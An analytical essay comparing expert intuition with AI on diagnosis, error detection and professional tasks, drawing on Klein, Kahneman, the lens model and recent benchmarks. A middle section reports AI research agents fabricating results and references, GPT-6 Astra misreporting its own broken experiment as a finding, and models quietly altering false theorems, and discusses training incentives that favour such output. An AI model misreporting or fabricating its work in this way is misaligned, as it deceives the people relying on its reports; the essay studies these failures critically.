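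The hardest cases exaggerate the AI's advantage over normal hospital practice, because a generalist who met one would usually ask a specialist for help. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The emergency cases are less open to this objection, and the AI still won by 33 percentage points. But neither set of cases shows whether patients would have been better off, because neither involved treating real patients.

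AI has also done well with real hospital records. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, a preview version of OpenAI's o1 beat practising physicians at emergency diagnosis using written documentation alone (Smithsonian magazine, *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*). The model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). So tidy case files probably don't fully explain the results with simulated patients.

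### Cues that nobody has written down

In both medical studies, someone had already examined the patient and put the findings into words. Microsoft's test measures whether a doctor or AI system knows what to ask about, an important part of expertise, but not whether they would notice something they were not looking for. A doctor at the bedside might see at once that a patient's skin looks grey, but would have to ask about it in the simulation. This probably puts the physicians at a disadvantage, though nobody knows how large it is.

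Fire commanders rely heavily on cues of this kind. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, so the commander went up to check, and then ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues thought the feeling could not be described, and that people learn it only by walking on both safe and unsafe roofs. A model trained on text therefore has very little to learn from. A sensor could measure how much a roof gives underfoot, but someone would have to collect readings from many burning buildings, including some whose roofs then collapsed. I think this gap is temporary, but it could last a long time if nobody collects the readings. The colour of smoke should be easier for a model to learn because cameras already record it.

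Microsoft's test also lacks time pressure, because the simulated patients do not get worse while the panel deliberates. Computers can decide quickly, and the chess network was fast enough for games that last a few minutes. But fire commanders also have to judge when to stop gathering information, because the fire gets worse while they gather it. At one factory fire, the commander saw flames coming through a wall and had his crew attack them before he had finished walking around the building. At a restaurant fire, another commander went down to the basement to look before ordering hoses, then lost valuable time running back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew.

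MAI-DxO has to make a similar judgement about when it has enough information, but waiting costs it money rather than time. Its next test should add time pressure. Microsoft plans to work with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will test how well the system can triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL.

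## How do experts notice that something is wrong?

The commander at the apartment fire changed his plan when he saw smoke at the eaves, because smoke there did not fit a fire that was still low in the building. Error detection means noticing that a situation, a result or one's own reasoning has gone wrong, and recovery means correcting the problem in time.

Experts need to see that a situation does not fit, catch their own mistakes, and recover before anyone comes to harm. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. A nurse might see at a glance that a baby is ill but not realise that she has misread the baby's chart. A surgeon might know at once that he has cut the wrong duct but be unable to repair it. We should therefore assess experts and AI systems on each skill separately.

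### Seeing that a situation does not fit

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews with nurses, fire commanders, weather forecasters, naval officers and others. In one, an experienced nurse who was training a new nurse walked past an incubator, and the baby inside caught her eye. Its skin was mottled and its belly slightly rounded. She looked more closely and found that its temperature had fallen over four readings and that a heel prick was still bleeding after several minutes. She fetched a doctor, who immediately started antibiotics. The new nurse had also noticed the falling temperature, but had responded by turning up the incubator's heat.

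In 1986 D. A. Cowan proposed that people detect a problem when small discrepancies add up past a threshold. Klein and colleagues thought this left out the hard part, recognizing that something is a discrepancy. The new nurse took the readings to mean that the baby was cold. Her instructor, who had watched many babies become seriously ill, recognized that pattern in the same readings.

Experts can also notice that something is missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his direction. He prepared his crew, but then noticed that no other ship in the area was sending messages about it. He decided the report was probably wrong, and there was indeed no missile.

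The silence was informative only because he knew what to expect. Suppose five nearby ships each have an 80% chance of detecting and reporting a real missile, independently. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is no missile, they will almost certainly be silent, so silence is about 3,000 times more likely without a missile than with one. An officer who has no idea how often ships report missiles cannot make this comparison even roughly, so he learns nothing from the silence.

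These incidents help explain how experts detect problems, but not how often they succeed, because Klein and colleagues did not count how often anything happened. Another of their nurses thought from a baby's appearance that its blood sugar was low, but a quick test showed a safe level. She repeated the test several times, each time suspecting the test strips or her own technique. A laboratory test finally gave a reading of 25, when anything under 45 was critical. She was right, but she had explained away evidence against her view, and experts can also go badly wrong by doing this. Studies of nuclear power plants and steel mills found that operators held on to their first explanation in the same way, while colleagues who arrived later often saw the problem. Only a count of how often experts are right and wrong when they doubt their instruments would show how far to trust them.

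### Cases chosen to mislead

In *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues compared experts with beginners by giving them the same cases. Twelve people at the University of Minnesota diagnosed four real cases of congenital heart disease, reading each typed file aloud one finding at a time and saying what they were thinking. Four were medical students who had just finished a six-week course, and four were trainees who had each been responsible for about 150 such patients. The other four counted as experts, but two had seen about 400 patients and two had seen between 5,000 and 10,000.

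The first case began with strong signs of a narrowed aortic valve, the valve through which the heart pumps blood to the body. The next finding was the absence of the click that such a valve usually makes as it opens. The patient actually had a rarer narrowing just below the valve. None of the students diagnosed it correctly, but two of the trainees and the two experts with more than 20 years in practice did.

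Of the eight people who got it wrong, two students thought the missing click supported their diagnosis, and another student and a trainee did not connect it with the valve. The other four, including the two less experienced experts, recognised that it counted against their diagnosis but kept the diagnosis anyway. One trainee remarked "no click, that's funny", but stopped worrying when an X-ray showed an enlarged aorta. She seems to have believed that the enlarged aorta causes the click, so the click would only have confirmed what she could already see on the X-ray. In fact, the tight valve causes both. Feltovich and colleagues found the same mistake in the students' introductory textbook.

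Six of the eight doctors never considered the correct diagnosis, although all six could describe the disease when the researchers asked them afterwards. Nothing in the case had brought it to mind. Of the other two, one of the most experienced doctors considered all three variants of the disease as soon as the first strong sign appeared. The other settled on the most common variant and dropped it as soon as he read that there was no click.

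A sample of twelve people is too small to show how much experience helps, and one of the two most experienced doctors misdiagnosed the fourth case, which both of the less experienced experts got right. The participants could also read in the file that there was no click, whereas the naval commander had the harder task of noticing for himself that the radio was quiet.

### Expectations can hide things

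Knowing what to look for can also stop people from seeing other things. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

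*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices in the experiment saw the gorilla either, though the result is often told as a joke at the experts' expense. The paper's subtitle still argues that expertise can increase this kind of blindness. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so a radiologist who had learned to pick out bright spots had little reason to attend to it. A program trained only to mark nodules would also ignore the gorilla, because it has no way to report one.

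Radiologists can miss a picture of a gorilla in a scan, and they could miss a disease they are not looking for in the same way. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the problem in radiology, some of which used medically important findings such as a large breast mass. Finding one abnormality can also make radiologists less likely to notice a second.

### Catching and correcting mistakes

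Doctors miss many medical errors as well. *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU* (Patel, Shine and Almoosa, 2014) summarises laboratory studies in which researchers planted errors in patients' cases. Individual physicians found fewer than half of the errors.

*Recovery at the edge of error* (Patel, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) compared attending physicians, who lead a hospital team, with residents, who are still training. Both groups made and caught errors. The attending physicians were better at detecting errors that involved several parts of a case, and they corrected errors as soon as they noticed them. Residents were more cautious, recovered more slowly, and caught errors that had more to do with procedure. Some of this difference may come from their jobs rather than their skill, since attending physicians make the main decisions while residents look after patients from day to day.

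Experts still seem to make mistakes. In a pilot study, researchers shadowed an attending physician, a resident and a medical student in intensive care. The attending physician worked fast and confidently and often made mistakes, but also detected and corrected more mistakes than the other two. The study had only one person at each level, so it is little more than an anecdote.

When an attending physician presented teams with two cases containing planted errors during hospital rounds, the teams found more of the errors than individuals had. But they also introduced new errors as the discussion went on, and left some of them uncorrected.

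Noticing errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than fixing them, at least in one surgical task. Pugh, Law and Cohen (2020), in *Use of error management theory to quantify and characterize residents’ error recovery*, watched videos of 20 surgical residents performing a simulated hernia repair. The residents made 314 errors and failed to notice nearly half, but fixed most of the ones they noticed. For example, someone who notices 50% of their errors and fixes 80% of those fixes 40% of the total. Fixing every error they notice would raise that only to 50%, whereas noticing every error, while still fixing 80%, would raise it to 80%.

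People have particular trouble noticing that their own judgement is faulty, even when they are experts who are very good at spotting other problems. A nurse can spot a sick baby because it looks different from the healthy babies the nurse remembers, but a bad intuition can feel exactly like a good one. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people's subjective experience is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. Kahneman had felt false confidence when assessing officer candidates, which he called the "illusion of validity".

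### Can AI find planted mistakes?

Mathematicians have tested AI in much the same way as Patel and colleagues tested doctors. *BrokenMath* (2025) describes 501 theorems that researchers altered to be false but plausible. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, checked them and discarded those that were too obviously false. The researchers then asked models to prove the theorems. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, treated the false theorem as true 29% of the time.

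GPT-5 is now several generations old, and models have since solved famous open problems. A newer test, BrokenArXiv, adds new results from research papers every month, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that a model gets no points if it claims to prove the false statement. It gets two if it says that it cannot complete the proof or has changed the statement, but does not say that the statement is false. Some models quietly add an assumption and call it "standard". Like the new nurse who turned up the heat, they deal with the difficulty without looking for its cause.

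In *MEDEC*, Asma Ben Abacha and colleagues tested whether models could find errors in medical notes. They used 3,848 clinical texts, many with a planted error in the diagnosis, treatment or another part of the note. The models were good at this, but doctors were better. The comparison used models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

A mistake in research may be impossible to find in the finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of AI-run research papers, half of which had hidden flaws in their methods. Audits of the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the code and logs raised accuracy to 81.5%. Much of the difficulty in detecting an error is therefore knowing where to look and having access to the evidence.

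### Can AI catch its own mistakes?

An AI agent running its own experiment has all the code and logs, so it is well placed to find errors. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do find them. They used three agents, each a language model that can run code and search the internet. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, working alone from the first idea to the finished paper, for a total of 117 papers.

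An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results. The researchers then went through every paper themselves and judged that none was good enough for a top conference. The main failures they found were made-up results or references, experiments too small to support a conclusion, and experiments that departed from the plan.

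| Share of papers with each problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work departs from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The agents had a chance to check and improve their work at three stages, but spent almost no time doing so. A lack of computing power does not seem to be the reason. When Zhang and colleagues gave Codex much faster hardware for eight of the topics, its average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26.

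Those models were from early 2026. A newer one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made a more interesting mistake in October, when Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models some of its employees' usual tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Astra ran a pilot experiment to evaluate other models. Astra had to set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a model can produce. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a model that reaches the limit too early returns no answer.

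GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, rather than a flaw in its own experiment.

GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers and did not invent any numbers, but it explained the gaps incorrectly. An experienced researcher would probably find it strange that so many runs had returned nothing, because a model that cannot solve a problem usually gives a wrong answer. Checking whether those runs had all reached the limit would have taken a few minutes, and fixing the problem would only have required raising the limit and running the experiment again.

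Hong and colleagues chose this single episode because it was instructive, so it does not show how often GPT-6 Astra makes such mistakes. The following month, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

### Why AI misses these errors

A lack of knowledge is the least likely explanation, because any model that can set up an experiment of this kind has almost certainly read that a low token limit cuts answers short. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that a model can know how to correct a mistake and still miss it. Tsui tested 14 openly available models by placing the same mistakes either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models that could correct a mistake in the user's message missed it in their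 own answer 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. The models resembled the six people in Minnesota who could describe the right disease but never thought of it.

Tsui suggested that the gap comes from the training text, which rarely shows someone making a mistake and then noticing it, because people usually publish the corrected version of their work. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers helps, because a model that fails to correct itself gets a lower score. If Tsui is right, this kind of gap is temporary, at least where someone can score the answer.

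Missing expectations explain the token-budget episode better. A researcher needs a sense of how many runs normally return nothing to find 22% suspicious, and people get this by running many experiments and learning why some failed. Experts can write some of these expectations down. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans* describes a test in which medical physicists and residents reviewed plans with planted errors. The checklist was more useful to the physicists, who already knew what a good plan looked like. Half of them noticed without it that the area to be treated did not match the prescription, and all of them noticed with it. None of the residents noticed without the checklist, and 17% did with it.

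A similar checklist for AI agents could include checking the token limit whenever many answers are missing, which would probably have prevented GPT-6 Astra's mistake. It would not help with faults that nobody has thought to list. Agents will need practice at finding those, and software experiments suit this well because developers can break an experiment on purpose, score whether the agent finds the fault, and repeat this thousands of times. A neonatal unit offers no such practice, and its records are unlikely to include how a baby looked to a nurse who walked past and saw nothing wrong. As with the spongy roof, AI could lag behind nurses here for a long time unless someone starts recording such cases.

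Training may also reward a finished answer more than an honest admission of failure. Suppose an impressive but flawed paper scores 1 if the grader misses the flaw and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *c*. An honest report that the experiment failed scores *h*. The flawed paper scores 1 − *c* on average, so training favours it whenever 1 − *c* is greater than *h*. If *h* is 0.3, graders have to catch more than 70% of flaws for training to favour the honest report. Judging by Luo and colleagues' audits, a grader who reads only the paper is unlikely to catch that many.

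This seems the best explanation for the made-up results, since an agent does not need expert judgement to copy numbers correctly from its own files. The evidence is indirect, because outsiders do not know exactly how the companies scored these agents in training. But the rate at which papers contradicted their own code or results ranged from 5% for Codex to 77% for Kimi Code, so the problem seems to depend heavily on how developers build and train a system. It should therefore be temporary if developers pay for graders who check the code and logs. Codex's low rate came partly from caution, though, since it planned fewer experiments than the other agents and often presented its papers as pilot studies.

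Bad incentives could have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's mistake too, because a key finding sounds better than a broken experiment. Developers could test this by giving the model the same logs and telling it they came from another researcher. If it noticed the low limit, it would have the right expectations but fail to apply them to its own work. If it still interpreted the logs as a finding about the models, it would need more experience of how experiments go wrong.

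Until these gaps close, people will have to check the AI's work, and they may do it poorly if they start from its conclusions. Klein and colleagues cite a flight-planning experiment in which people missed flaws in a computer's recommendations when their job was to review them. In a different experiment, people worked out the answer themselves while the computer flagged problems in their reasoning, and they handled difficult cases better.

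## When is expert intuition better than a formula?

People who work out their own answer before looking at the AI's still have to decide how far to trust their own. Their confidence is a poor guide. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein suggest asking instead where the intuition could have come from. They borrow Herbert Simon's account, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, which provides the answer. If this is right, an intuition can only be as good as the cues and the expert's chance to learn them.

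### The conditions for skilled intuition

People can develop skilled intuition only where the available cues are reliable, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein call the reliability of these cues the validity of the environment.

A building about to collapse in a fire probably gives early signs, even if nobody can name them. The stock market is different, because if public information showed that a share was cheap, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Long-term political forecasts fail for a similar reason. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that such long-term forecasting is impossible.

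An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain. A poker player can make a good bet and lose, but good bets pay off over many hands, so players can learn which bets are good. Experience in one valid environment may not help in another. A veteran firefighter has had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper behaves when its steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

Feedback on outcomes may improve intuition only slowly. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) analysed experiments in which people practised predicting an outcome from a few cues, for about 100 attempts on average. People got better, but there was no sign that telling them the outcomes helped. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. A single outcome carries little information when chance plays a large part, so people may need far more than 100 of them. Some jobs provide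 that many over a career, but a good teacher could save a lot of time.

Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings with such feedback *wicked environments*. One of his examples is an early 20th-century physician whose hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid were often right. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was making his hunches come true by spreading the disease.

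More practice would only have made this physician more confident, and his records would mislead a machine too. A model trained on them would learn to pick the same patients, and it would score well on a test from the same ward because those patients did get typhoid. Someone would have to change what the physician did, for example by making him wash his hands, to discover that he had no skill at diagnosis.

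### Which professionals have real skill?

Psychologists once disagreed about whether experts were any good, partly because they studied different ones. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive researchers had preferred fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays still. Kahneman and Klein summarise his review of the evidence:

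| Performance of experienced people | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

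The experts who perform poorly have harder tasks, not less intelligence or training. A personnel selector has to predict how a stranger will behave in a new job, and never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. A grain inspector has an easier task because the grain does not change during inspection and someone else can check the result.

Kahneman and Klein call the mixed results in the last row *fractionated expertise*, and think most professions are like this. Auditors may be good at checking how much money customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced. Skill at one task makes people overconfident at the other, and outsiders find it hard to tell which tasks the expert is good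 at.

This makes "as good as a doctor" a poor standard for AI. Auditors may never have been good at detecting fraud, so a system beating them at it would be little evidence of how it compares with them at checking accounts.

### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl's 1954 review found that simple formulas nearly always forecast better than clinicians, and it led to many more comparisons. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 of them, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinician was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The tasks where they were much more accurate included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

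The clinicians tied slightly more often than they lost, although people often describe the results as a crushing defeat for them. A tie still favours the formula in practice, because a formula costs almost nothing to use. Kahneman and Klein also point out that none of these studies found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. The formulas were often wrong too, but they did better because they picked up weak cues and gave them the same weight every time.

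A formula can beat the person it imitates because it is more consistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 861 psychiatric patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used each patient's 11 scores to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build these formulas, yet 25 of the 29 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated.

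The gain was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Another formula, which researchers had derived from real diagnoses, added three of the scores and subtracted two others. Its correlation was 0.44, and the best psychologist's was 0.39.

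A weighted sum could be more accurate than the psychologists even if, as they believed, the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores that such a sum cannot capture. Goldberg describes an earlier experiment in which researchers set a rule that was not a weighted sum. After a lot of practice, one person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones, while a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers had a correlation of 0.89.

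### Why the copy beats the original

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed, explains how this can happen. People cannot see the outcome they want to predict, so they look at it through cues, as if through a lens. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcome and another to the expert's judgements. The expert's accuracy is then

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

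- *Accuracy* is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
- *Re* is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- *Rs* is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgements. It is 1 for someone who applies the same weights every time.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. It is high if the expert gives each cue roughly the weight it deserves.
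- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums fail to predict. It is positive if the expert has valid knowledge that the sums miss, such as an important combination of cues or a cue that is not on the list.

Replacing the expert with their own formula makes Rs equal to 1, so the second term disappears and the accuracy is G·Re. The formula loses whatever the expert knew beyond the weighted sum, but it applies the same weights every time.

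Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7. The formula scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If C is 0, the expert scores 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The square root that multiplies C is about 0.43, so the expert's score rises to 0.63 if C is 0.3 and to 0.76 if C is 0.6. The expert beats the formula only if C is above about 0.50. A formula fitted to the outcomes themselves would score 0.80, and the expert would need a C above about 0.69 to beat it.

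Real experts have much less of this extra knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 task settings and found that C averaged 0.05 overall and 0.17 for experts. But experts may also need less extra knowledge than in the example to match their own formulas. In the settings with experts, G averaged 0.68, Re 0.74 and Rs 0.83, so the break-even value of C is only about 0.23. This calculation is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks, but it suggests that many experts are only slightly worse than their own formulas and that some are better.

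Pooling experts' judgements can also make them more consistent. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, compared with 0.33 for the formula fitted to it. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so using the formula could remove little more.

A low Rs can mean that the expert is inconsistent, or that the expert consistently follows a rule that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. This ambiguity is one objection to the lens model. But if the rule were valid, it would raise C, which is usually small.

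A more serious objection is that most of the experiments gave people a short list of cues with their values, which did part of the expert's work for them. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, but only 0.03 when they were given the values. In tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.62 for people who worked out the cues themselves and 0.46 for those who didn't have to. The tasks also differed in other ways, but experiments that supply the cues may well leave out what experts do best.

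### Where should experts keep an edge?

Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms clearly outperform people when validity is very low or very high. The lens model shows why, and also where experts might keep an edge. The expert and their formula do equally well when

C = G × Re/√(1 − Re²) × √((1 − Rs)/(1 + Rs))

If G and Rs stay the same and Re is 0.95, an expert would need a C of 1.15 to beat the formula, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. When a formula predicts the outcome almost perfectly, an expert has very little to add, and people sometimes lose concentration. This is why airports run their shuttle trains automatically.

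If Re is 0.4, the expert needs a C of only 0.17. Whether the expert can reach that depends on why the formula predicts so badly. If the outcome is mostly chance, the expert has nothing more to know, so C is close to zero and the formula predicts better because it is consistent. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where few borrowers default and the cues are weak. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers with algorithms, which made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer.

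But the formula may also predict badly because it leaves out the right cues. The spongy roof in the plastics factory was an excellent cue that no formula would have included. Experts should therefore still outperform formulas between the two extremes, where cues reliably predict outcomes but are rich and hard to list.

There is less evidence for this middle region than for the extremes. Clinicians beat the formula in only 8 of the 136 comparisons, and even skilled professionals may only match one. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and rain better than a computer model then in use, but only about as well as a simple weighted sum.

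In much of the middle region, nobody has been able to build a formula that competes with the experts. Kahneman and Klein say this requires a trustworthy list of variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. Firefighting meets few of these requirements. If experts have an advantage only because nobody can list the cues they use, they could lose it quickly to a machine that doesn't need the list.

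### Language models do not need the list

A language model can read a hospital note or a business plan without anyone first turning it into numbers, and it can also produce the numbers. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) proposes mapping the cues experts use to judge innovation, including ones they use unconsciously, and then having a model rate how much of each cue a text contains. A model that judges the text directly can in principle combine an expert's C with consistency closer to a formula's.

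The emergency diagnosis study from April 2026 is a fair test of the middle region, because hospital notes are full of cues that would be hard to list. Physicians should have had an edge, but OpenAI's model beat them. Hard-to-list cues gave experts an edge over formulas, but they don't seem to give experts one over language models when the cues are in writing. Experts may still have an edge when the cues are not written down, as with a spongy roof or a patient's grey skin.

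Consistency is another advantage, though a limited one. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that people become less consistent as the number of cues grows, and that language models often label text more consistently than people do. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Averaging 29 psychologists' judgments works well because they make different mistakes, whereas averaging 29 answers from the same model removes only its random variation.

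Models also do not always use the cues they can identify. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested models on 500 scenarios, checking whether they could identify a cue when asked and whether the same cue affected their judgement. Models could identify a cue without giving it corresponding weight in their decisions, much like the trainee who found the missing click odd but kept her diagnosis.

*Represented but misread* (2026) divides the AI's side of the lens model into two steps, encoding the cues in the model's internal numbers and reading them out into an answer. Researchers can only infer which cues a person used from that person's judgements, but they can look inside a model to see whether it encoded a cue that its answer ignored. The paper concludes that post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, changes how the model reads out what it has encoded. A gap in the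 second step should therefore be temporary, because the information is already in the model and developers control the training that determines how it gets used.

### Learning from flawed judgement

Training a formula on experts' judgements can remove their random errors but keeps the errors they share, a limit that training on outcomes does not have. Goldberg's formula for the average of all 29 psychologists scored 0.33, well below the 0.44 of the formula that researchers had derived from real diagnoses. In a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned that if judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a computer that imitates them will weight it wrongly too.

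It is not obvious which judgements a model should copy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which uses the lens model to compare how language models and organisations weight cues, notes that practitioners' decisions can depart from their organisation's guidelines. A model trained on the guidelines could therefore learn different weights from one trained on the decisions.

Disability assessments in Poland show how hard this problem can be. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, compared 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of them read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and decided whether the person needed constant or long-term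 care. In Poland, a "yes" can entitle a family to substantial support.

The researchers tried to induce two well-known biases. In some descriptions they put all the difficulties first, and in others they attached a photograph of the person looking unhappy. Neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models, although the changes may have been too subtle.

The models also resembled the experts in that their ratings of how well people functioned had no significant relationship with their decisions about care. Physicians approved care an average of 3.67 times and psychologists 5.35 times, even though the two professions rated people's functioning similarly. The models averaged 3.57 approvals, close to the physicians' average.

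Interviews suggested a reason. Polish regulations ask whether a person can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Most physicians took this to mean needs such as getting out of bed, eating and dressing, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models defined the phrase as the physicians did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned communication needs, but this did not lead it to approve care more often.

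Wodziński and colleagues call the narrower reading a reductionist bias, but the physicians may have been following the regulations, which refer to "an impairment of bodily function". The samples were also small, so the missing correlation is weak evidence of inconsistency. The study does not show that the models learned their reading from physicians. The researchers suggest it could come from the original training text or from post-training, and propose comparing models before and after post-training to find out.

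More fundamentally, the study had no correct answers against which to check anyone's judgments. A personality test can be checked against a diagnosis, but nobody had established how much care these fictional people needed, and doing so would require agreement on what counts as a need. More computing power or more past decisions would not settle this. Boards could follow up real applicants, including how those they turned down managed without support. Developers could then train on outcomes as well as opinions, though people would still have to decide which outcomes matter.

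## Which parts of professional work do AI tests leave out?

Nobody could mark the Polish assessors' decisions because the assessors disagreed about what the question meant. Benchmark writers avoid this by choosing the problem, supplying the information needed to solve it, and deciding in advance what counts as a good answer and when the task is over. Professionals often have to do all of this themselves.

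An accountancy exam might give a company's figures and ask how much tax the company owes. In practice, the company's owner might come in because the bank account is always empty, and the accountant has to find out whether the cause is tax, late-paying customers or theft. The figures are in several places and some are wrong. Nobody says how thorough to be, so the accountant also has to judge when more checking would cost the client more than it could save.

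Microsoft's medical test included some of this work, since the AI had to ask for findings and decide when it had enough information. But every patient in the test had something to diagnose. A family doctor sees many patients with nothing seriously wrong and has to notice the few who are in danger.

### When the instructions are complete

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), the best-known test of AI on professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task took a person about seven hours. The model receives written instructions, often with reference files, and produces work such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the result with a human's version without knowing which is which.

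When OpenAI published the test, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These results are impressive, but an experienced professional had already done part of the job by deciding what to ask for and collecting the files. When OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to look in the files and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes physical work and tasks that involve communication between people or require extensive tacit knowledge. Even if a model matched professionals on all 1,320 tasks, we would therefore learn little about whether it has the abilities Collins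 studied.

Every loss also counts the same in the win rate. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, a category for mistakes such as misdiagnosing a patient. An employer would probably care more about avoiding these mistakes than about a few more wins on formatting.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP. Their own 206-task test covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but it makes the test less useful for comparing AI with professionals in general.

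### Messy tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how far its own tests differ from real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 features that make a task "messy" and scores each task by how many it has. For example, a task is messier if a mistake could be irreversible, if the situation changes while the agent is working, or if the agent has to seek out information, coordinate with others in real time, or work without being told exactly how the result will be scored.

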